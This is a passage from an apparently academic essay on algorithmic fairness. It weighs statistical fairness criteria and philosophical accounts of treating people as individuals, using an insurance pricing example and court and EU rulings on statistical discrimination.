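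These are good reasons not to treat a statistical criterion as sufficient for justice. They don't show that comparing groups is a mistake, and the Kentucky finding is itself a comparison between groups. Narayanan has accepted elsewhere that error rates are a useful diagnostic that can alert people to a problem in the wider system. This is close to Hedden's view that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness without being unfair in themselves.

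### Which criteria anyone can check

Most of the fairness criteria don't require anyone to know an individual's risk, but a few of the alternatives that philosophers and economists have proposed do.

| Requirement | Data needed to check it |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Each person's group and prediction |
| Calibration within groups, predictive parity, equalized odds, base rate tracking | The same, plus one outcome per person |
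| Grant's version of equalized odds, which counts errors against a person's disposition | Each person's own risk |
| Equal premiums for equally risky drivers | Each person's own risk |
| Hedden's stipulation that every score equals the person's own chance | Each person's own risk |

The criteria in the second row compare rates across many people, so it doesn't matter that each outcome happens only once. Gaps in court records still make these criteria hard to check.

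More records of single outcomes won't help with the last three rows. Suppose a tool gives 100 men and 100 women a score of 0.6 and flags them all. Each man has a 0.6 risk of reoffending, while 60 of the women are certain to reoffend and 40 are certain not to. If the men reoffend at the expected rate, the records will show 60 reoffenders and 40 non-reoffenders of each sex. The tool is calibrated for both sexes, and its true and false positive rates are 100% for both, so it also satisfies equalized odds. Yet 40 of the women it flagged posed no risk, while every man it flagged posed some.

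That an outcome is one-off is therefore no reason to prefer equalized odds to calibration. Both are equally easy to check, and neither would reveal the error about the 40 women. Discovering that error would require a better reference class, perhaps one based on a recorded trait that most of those women share, and equalizing the error rates does not help anyone find one.

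## Whether judging people by what others did wrongs them

Viganò and colleagues illustrate a moral intuition with their two car insurance models, one trained on a driver's own record and the other on many drivers' records. If the driver pays more under the second model because other people her age drive badly, she can object that their driving isn't her fault.

The driver, here called Anna, has the same figures as in the earlier credibility example. She has driven for five years without an accident, and her class averages 0.10 accidents a year. The model based on her own record estimates her rate at zero, the model based on other drivers estimates it at 0.10, and the credibility formula, which combines the two, estimates it at 0.0875.

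Viganò and colleagues explain Anna's complaint with the principle that we ought to treat people as individuals, which many philosophers and lawyers accept in some form. They don't fully define the principle, but they think it rules out expecting someone to act as similar people have acted. Other considerations can outweigh the principle, so an emergency doctor may still rely on statistics about a patient's race if this makes the patient more likely to survive.

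Their own example, which supposes that people in their sixties have the fewest accidents, raises a difficulty. The other-drivers model would give a woman of 65 a discount because other people her age drive carefully. The insurer judges her by her age group just as much as it judges Anna by hers, but she seems to have little to complain about. Perhaps Anna objects less to the use of other drivers' data than to the higher premium that results.

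### What treating someone as an individual requires

In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson argues that autonomy, rather than physical separateness, makes people individuals in the morally important sense. Rocks are physically separate too, and conjoined twins are two individuals even though their bodies are joined. Autonomous people have wills of their own, and their choices partly shape their lives and characters. Respecting someone as an individual therefore means giving reasonable weight to any available evidence of her choices and, when predicting what she will do, leaving room for her to choose differently. Eidelson compares ignoring a person's choices to judging a work of art while disregarding everything the artist did to the raw materials.

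This account requires an insurer to consider certain facts, but never to ignore relevant ones. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, had already argued that the principle doesn't forbid generalizing from past cases. So an insurer disrespects Anna if its other-drivers model uses only her age and sex when evidence of how she drives is available. The model could be acceptable if it also included her braking and speed, even though other people's accidents determine how much these count.

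A model that uses only a person's own record can fail the same test. Eidelson gives the example of an employer or licensing board that rejects an applicant for his criminal history despite obvious evidence that he has reformed. The history is entirely his own, but the decision ignores what he has since made of himself. An insurer would make the same mistake if it charged a man more for two crashes he caused at 19 and ignored proof that he had stopped drinking.

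Eidelson adds that respecting individuals sometimes requires considering their group. If racial bias distorts some of the indicators that colleges use, an admissions officer who ignores race will misjudge what Black applicants have achieved. An estimate based only on one person's record can't correct for the bias, because the record doesn't show how bias affected it.

Lippert-Rasmussen has a broader account, which Munch and Knudsen quote in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*. On this account, we treat someone as an individual if and only if we take account of all relevant information that is reasonably available, whether statistical or not. If the insurer has both kinds of data, neither of its models meets this standard. The other-drivers model ignores Anna's five clean years, and the own-record model ignores everything that insurers know about other drivers. The combined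 estimate of 0.0875 meets the standard, although Viganò and colleagues would classify it as group-based.

Eidelson objects that this reduces a particular way of wronging people to a breach of a general duty to use evidence carefully. An insurer that overlooks a survey when pricing a warehouse's coverage has also ignored relevant information, but it hasn't failed to treat the warehouse as an individual.

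Munch and Knudsen think neither account is quite right. In their main example, Parker, a head of admissions, discards Muhammad's application because his name suggests that he belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate. Eidelson can say that Parker ignores Muhammad's autonomy, but locking someone up wrongfully also disregards his autonomy and needn't involve failing to see him as an individual. Munch and Knudsen propose that we should treat people as agents, which means noticing whether they act alone or through an organized group with aims of its own. Races and sexes affect what people can do, but they don't make decisions as a delivery company does. On this view, an insurer could reasonably treat crashes caused by the company's tight schedules as partly the company's doing, not just its drivers'.

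The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that when we form a belief about someone from statistics, we should consider the possibility that this person is an exception. Viganò and colleagues also discuss this rule of consideration. An estimate of 0.10 already implies that Anna probably won't crash next year, but the insurer should also consider that her own risk may differ from her class's. It could do this while using the other-drivers model, for example by setting a provisional premium and reviewing it later.

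People can be exceptions to their own past too. Munch and Knudsen quote Wasserman's complaint that such reasoning ignores a person's capacity to "diverge from his associates or from his past." That objection applies to both models. Moss's rule is also disputed. Smartt (2020) argues in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration* that Moss's account of legal proof depends on the rule and that we should reject the account.

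### Foreseeing and avoiding a bad score

Jorgensen interprets the right to be treated as an individual as a claim to a fair distribution of the benefits and burdens of public law. One person's wrongdoing doesn't justify imposing extra costs on another person from the same demographic group. She therefore accepts statistical prediction in criminal law, but only under three conditions:

- **Control:** people can deliberately avoid having the trait that officials use as a predictor.
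- **Transparency:** people know which traits officials use and roughly how.
- **Burdens:** if using the trait imposes extra burdens that people can't avoid, the same people must gain more from its use than they lose.

Race and sex fail the first condition. So does living in a high-crime neighborhood, because many residents have little real chance of leaving. Buying large quantities of ammonium nitrate fertilizer, which can be used in bombs, passes. Jorgensen concludes that the conditions rule out the most common uses of algorithms in bail decisions and in policing street crime, though they might allow some uses against white-collar crime.

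None of these conditions depends on whose records the predictor used. For example, a secret formula trained only on a man's own past would fail the transparency condition. Jorgensen thinks a practice can violate the underlying right even if it predicts nothing about the person. Under cash bail, for instance, defendants must pay a deposit to stay out of jail before trial, and the poorest are jailed because they can't. She cites a median bail of $10,000 and a median income of $15,109 a year among people detained because they can't pay.

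Her account is specific to criminal law, and an insurer doesn't have the powers of a state. If the conditions applied to insurance anyway, using age would fail the control condition, while using braking could pass if the insurer told drivers about it.

| Account | Own-record model | Other-drivers model |
|---|---|---|
| Viganò and colleagues | Treats Anna as an individual | Pro tanto wrong |
| Eidelson | Wrong if it ignores evidence of her later choices | Acceptable if it gives her choices due weight |
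| Lippert-Rasmussen | Fails if other drivers' records are reasonably available | Fails if her own record is reasonably available |
| Moss | Must allow that she may have changed | Must allow that she may differ from her class |
| Jorgensen, extended to insurance | Fails if the insurer keeps the predictors secret | Fails if it uses age or sex |

Only Viganò and colleagues distinguish the models by whose data each model uses. The others ask what the insurer knows about Anna, what it ignores and what she can do about it.

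Other moral reasons can count against using someone's own data. Viganò and colleagues cite the political philosopher David Miller, who thinks statistics about a job candidate's group can't determine whether the candidate deserves the job, though statistics about the candidate alone may be relevant. But Miller also thinks an employer shouldn't reject a woman because she might become pregnant, even if the evidence concerns only her. He argues that social justice would require the employer to bear part of the cost of raising children.

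### Philosophers who deny the wrong

Some philosophers reject the principle altogether. Arneson (2006), in *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?*, calls the demand to respond to each person as a unique individual "hopeless." He argues that an employer wants to know how someone will behave on particular occasions, and even the person's own history of absenteeism is only a statistical indicator. Michael Levin, whom Viganò and colleagues also cite, denies that using statistics about people is even pro tanto wrong.

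Arneson thinks discrimination is wrong when it comes from unwarranted hostility or from beliefs formed in a culpably careless way. Someone who normally checks the evidence about people, but assumes things about Black people, is prejudiced even if the assumptions are true. By this standard, an insurer that studied everyone's accident data with equal care could use the other-drivers model without wronging anyone. An insurer that applied the own-record model only to immigrants, because it disliked them, would act wrongly.

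Viganò and colleagues reply that they claim only a prima facie moral difference between the two practices, and that no moral philosopher they know of has rejected the distinction. But Arneson's argument can threaten the distinction even if he never mentions it, because if predicting someone's conduct from group statistics isn't wrong in any respect, group-based estimates involve no special wrong that needs justifying.

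In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly (2018) takes a less sweeping position. In 1965, staff at Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia, refused to serve anyone who looked queer because the managers considered queer young people troublemakers. Protesters asked Dewey's to judge customers by their behavior. Beeghly points out that this complaint would stand even if the generalization had been true.

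But Beeghly also imagines a five-year-old who loses her mother in a grocery store and looks for help from someone in a uniform. The child judges a stranger by apparent group membership and takes no interest in anything else about that person, yet it's hard to believe she does anything wrong. She isn't prejudiced, harms nobody and doesn't reinforce anyone's oppression. Beeghly concludes that failing to treat people as individuals can't by itself explain when stereotyping is wrong, although it may be part of the explanation.

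Hinsch doesn't object to statistical reasoning about people as such. He doesn't count higher premiums for young drivers as unjustified age discrimination, since they reflect the risk of claims. In his view, discrimination is wrong because it imposes unreasonable burdens, which usually come from many decisions together. If only one employer refuses to hire women, a rejected applicant can easily find work elsewhere, but she can't if nearly every employer refuses. Viganò and colleagues, by contrast, hold that even a single group-based prediction is pro tanto wrong.

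Hinsch also considers what should happen when the person knows something the predictor doesn't. An airline passenger knows that he isn't carrying a bomb, but security staff can't be sure he is telling the truth, so they calculate his risk of a false alarm differently than he does. Suppose an employer screens applicants for plans to leave within a year. Forty percent have such plans, and the test wrongly flags 20% of those who don't. An applicant who knows she will stay faces a 20% risk of a wrong flag. The employer doesn't know her plans, so it puts the risk at 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%.

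Hinsch denies that decision-makers must always adopt the other person's estimate, since that would mean acting on information they don't have. That seems right, but the employer could still give her a chance to provide the information.

### What people think

Viganò and colleagues support their intuition with a 2018 study by Reuben Binns and colleagues of how people perceive justice in algorithmic decisions. In the qualitative part of the study, some participants discussing imagined automated decisions accepted predictions based on a person's own past behavior but objected to predictions based on information about other people. In online experiments, the researchers varied how the computer explained its decisions. The style of explanation affected judgments of fairness mainly when participants could compare several styles.

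The interviews are evidence that some people share the intuition, but they don't establish how common it is or what people are objecting to. A driver's own record mostly contains things she did, while a group model often uses facts she can't change, such as her age. Someone who dislikes the group model may object, as Jorgensen would, to the use of facts the driver can't control, and not to the use of other people's accidents.

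An experiment could separate these explanations by describing two premiums that are equally high, equally accurate and equally easy to lower, one based on the participant's own record and the other on other people's records. Even if most participants still preferred the premium based on their own record, that wouldn't show that they wanted equal error rates for the other premium.

### What courts and legislators have restricted

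In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered a city department that took larger pension contributions from women because women live longer on average. Women contributed almost 15% more than men on the same salary and so took home less pay. The Court accepted that the generalization was true but held that the practice violated the federal ban on sex discrimination in employment. The statute protects individuals, and many women don't live as long as the average man. In 1983, the Court extended the rule to pensions that paid women less each month.

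In *Manhart*, the Supreme Court said that employers must not treat people "as simply components of a racial, religious, sexual, or national class." Eidelson traces how some justices later used this language to oppose government decisions based on race. He thinks the word "simply" creates a false choice, since a decision-maker can consider both a person's group and that person's choices.

The ruling left employers free to predict lifespans from mortality tables that combined men and women. A woman's contributions could therefore still depend on when other people had died, and the people in a combined table were less similar to her than those in a women's table. The Court also didn't require equal error rates. If women live longer than men and contribute the same amount for the same monthly pension, they can expect to receive more for their money. Equal contributions would then fail the calibration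 test that Baumann and Loi propose for private insurance, but the law requires them.

The European Union has a similar rule for insurance. A 2004 directive prohibited different premiums for men and women, but let member states keep an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exception, effective December 21, 2012, because it had no time limit and could have postponed equal treatment indefinitely. Insurers can still use other risk factors, such as age and the type of car, so they can use the other-drivers model for new policies as long as they don't charge men and women differently. Hinsch notes that women now pay the same as men for car insurance even though they cause fewer accidents on average.

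A Finnish case comes closer to Anna's complaint. In 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal considered a lender's refusal to give a man credit for an online purchase. The lender had scored him by his age, sex, first language and place of residence, based on how other people with these characteristics had repaid their debts. He had no record of payment defaults, and the lender hadn't examined his own income or finances. He would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal prohibited the practice and backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000.

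The lender had used other people's conduct instead of evidence about the applicant's own finances, which is close to what Viganò and colleagues object to. But the legal violation was discrimination based on protected characteristics. The decision doesn't prevent lenders from scoring people by their income and debts, with weights learned from other borrowers, and it didn't require the lender to equalize its errors between men and women.

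Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing an offense solely from profiling or from personality traits and characteristics. The recital lists nationality, place of residence, number of children, debt and type of car as examples, and cites the presumption of innocence. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines confirm that the article doesn't prohibit all crime prediction.

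This rule also doesn't distinguish a person's own data from other people's. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their movements or spending. A system that predicted a man's future crimes solely from his own shopping history could therefore be illegal, even if its false positive rates were equal across ethnic groups.

American judges have also rejected an estimate based on a defendant's own conduct. As Jorgensen recounts, a court convicted Charles Shonubi of smuggling heroin into the United States on eight trips, but the authorities knew only the amount he was carrying when they caught him. To set his sentence, the trial court multiplied that amount by eight. The appeals court sent the case back for resentencing because this wasn't specific evidence of the total. The prosecution then used the average amounts seized from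 other smugglers at the same airport, and the appeals court rejected that too, because the figures concerned drug trafficking in general. Neither estimate included evidence of what Shonubi carried on the other seven trips.

In *The Specific Evidence Rule*, Kotsoglou (2022) defends courts that refuse to decide cases on group statistics alone. An inference from a group's rate applies equally to every member, so the organizers in the gatecrasher example could win against everyone in the crowd, including those who had paid. Kotsoglou thinks the requirement of specific evidence is a political decision that reflects the value of personal autonomy, not a scientific discovery about probability.

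Not all judges accept the requirement. The trial judge in Shonubi's case followed the appeals court but complained that its rule had no legal basis. In England, the Court of Appeal first held that DNA evidence alone couldn't support a conviction, but later said that no legal principle prevented a jury from considering a case where the only evidence was the defendant's DNA on an object at the crime scene.

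### Whether an equal spread of errors would repair the wrong

Suppose Viganò and colleagues are right that the other-drivers model is pro tanto wrong. Their suggestion that equalized odds might help make it fair overall has some appeal, because people accept similar conditions elsewhere. Forcing people to fight would normally be wrong, and even a just war wouldn't justify drafting only the poor. Whether a draft is permissible depends partly on how the government distributes the burden.

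But a draft needs a fair distribution because it imposes a heavy burden, and other heavy burdens need one too, even when they involve no prediction about anyone. A city shouldn't put all its waste incinerators in one neighborhood, even though choosing the sites doesn't involve judging residents by what other people did. If it matters whether wrongly high premiums fall equally on different groups, it should also matter when the insurer bases each premium on the driver's own record. The pro tanto wrong therefore doesn't explain why only group-based estimates would need equal error rates.

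Equalizing error rates also doesn't treat anyone more as an individual, as the earlier example with two groups of 1,000 showed, though using better evidence can. Suppose 100 safe drivers from each of two ethnic groups apply for insurance, and the insurer, relying on its model, wrongly charges a high-risk premium to 30 from the first group and 10 from the second. The insurer could change its method in several ways.

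| Change | First group, wrongly charged | Second group, wrongly charged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Charge more safe drivers in the second group | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Use different thresholds for the two groups | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Accept evidence of drivers' own driving, which clears 60% of those wrongly charged | 12 | 4 | 16 |

The second and third rows equalize the false positive rates, but the insurer knows nothing more about anyone's driving. In the last row, the insurer considers more facts about each driver and wrongly charges 24 fewer people, but safe drivers in the first group are still three times as likely to pay too much. Someone could reasonably want to remove that gap too, but their objection would be about fairness between groups, not about judging Anna by other people's conduct.

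Equal rates can still cause unequal harm. Hinsch points out that a bad credit score can hurt a poor person much more than a well-paid professional. Similarly, a $600 surcharge might make one driver cancel a vacation and force another to give up the car she needs for work.

Eidelson's and Lippert-Rasmussen's accounts of treating people as individuals suggest a more direct remedy, which is for the insurer to consider better evidence, such as how Anna drives. But a device that records her braking can also record where she goes. She might reasonably prefer a rough estimate based on other drivers to constant monitoring, so the insurer should let her choose.

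Jorgensen's conditions support giving people notice. If Anna knows that the insurer counts hard braking, she can change how she drives or challenge the rule. Insurers and police forces sometimes prefer secrecy, because people who know the predictors might manipulate them. Jorgensen replies that manipulation causes trouble only when people can easily change the predictor without changing what it is supposed to predict. Students who practice reasoning to improve their scores on the law school admission test, for example, also become better prepared for law school. Notice helps Anna much less if the insurer uses her age, which she can't change.

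A right of reply suits Moss's rule, because the person can often best explain why she is an exception. The job applicant in the earlier example could describe her plans, and the man who had stopped drinking could show his medical records. EU data protection law already gives people a similar right. When a company's fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the person can usually ask for human review, give their own view and contest the decision.

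None of these remedies fully removes the wrong as Viganò and colleagues define it. Other people's accidents still determine how much Anna's braking should affect her premium, and a human reviewer will judge her explanation partly from experience with other drivers. But better evidence can make the estimate depend more on facts about her, and a reply lets her point out facts that the insurer missed, while equalizing the error rates does neither.

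A right to appeal can create new inequalities. A driver with a flexible job and complete documents will find it easier to appeal than one who works nights and has recently immigrated. An insurer that offers appeals should therefore compare how often it overcharges safe drivers in different groups, before and after appeals, to find out which groups the process is failing.
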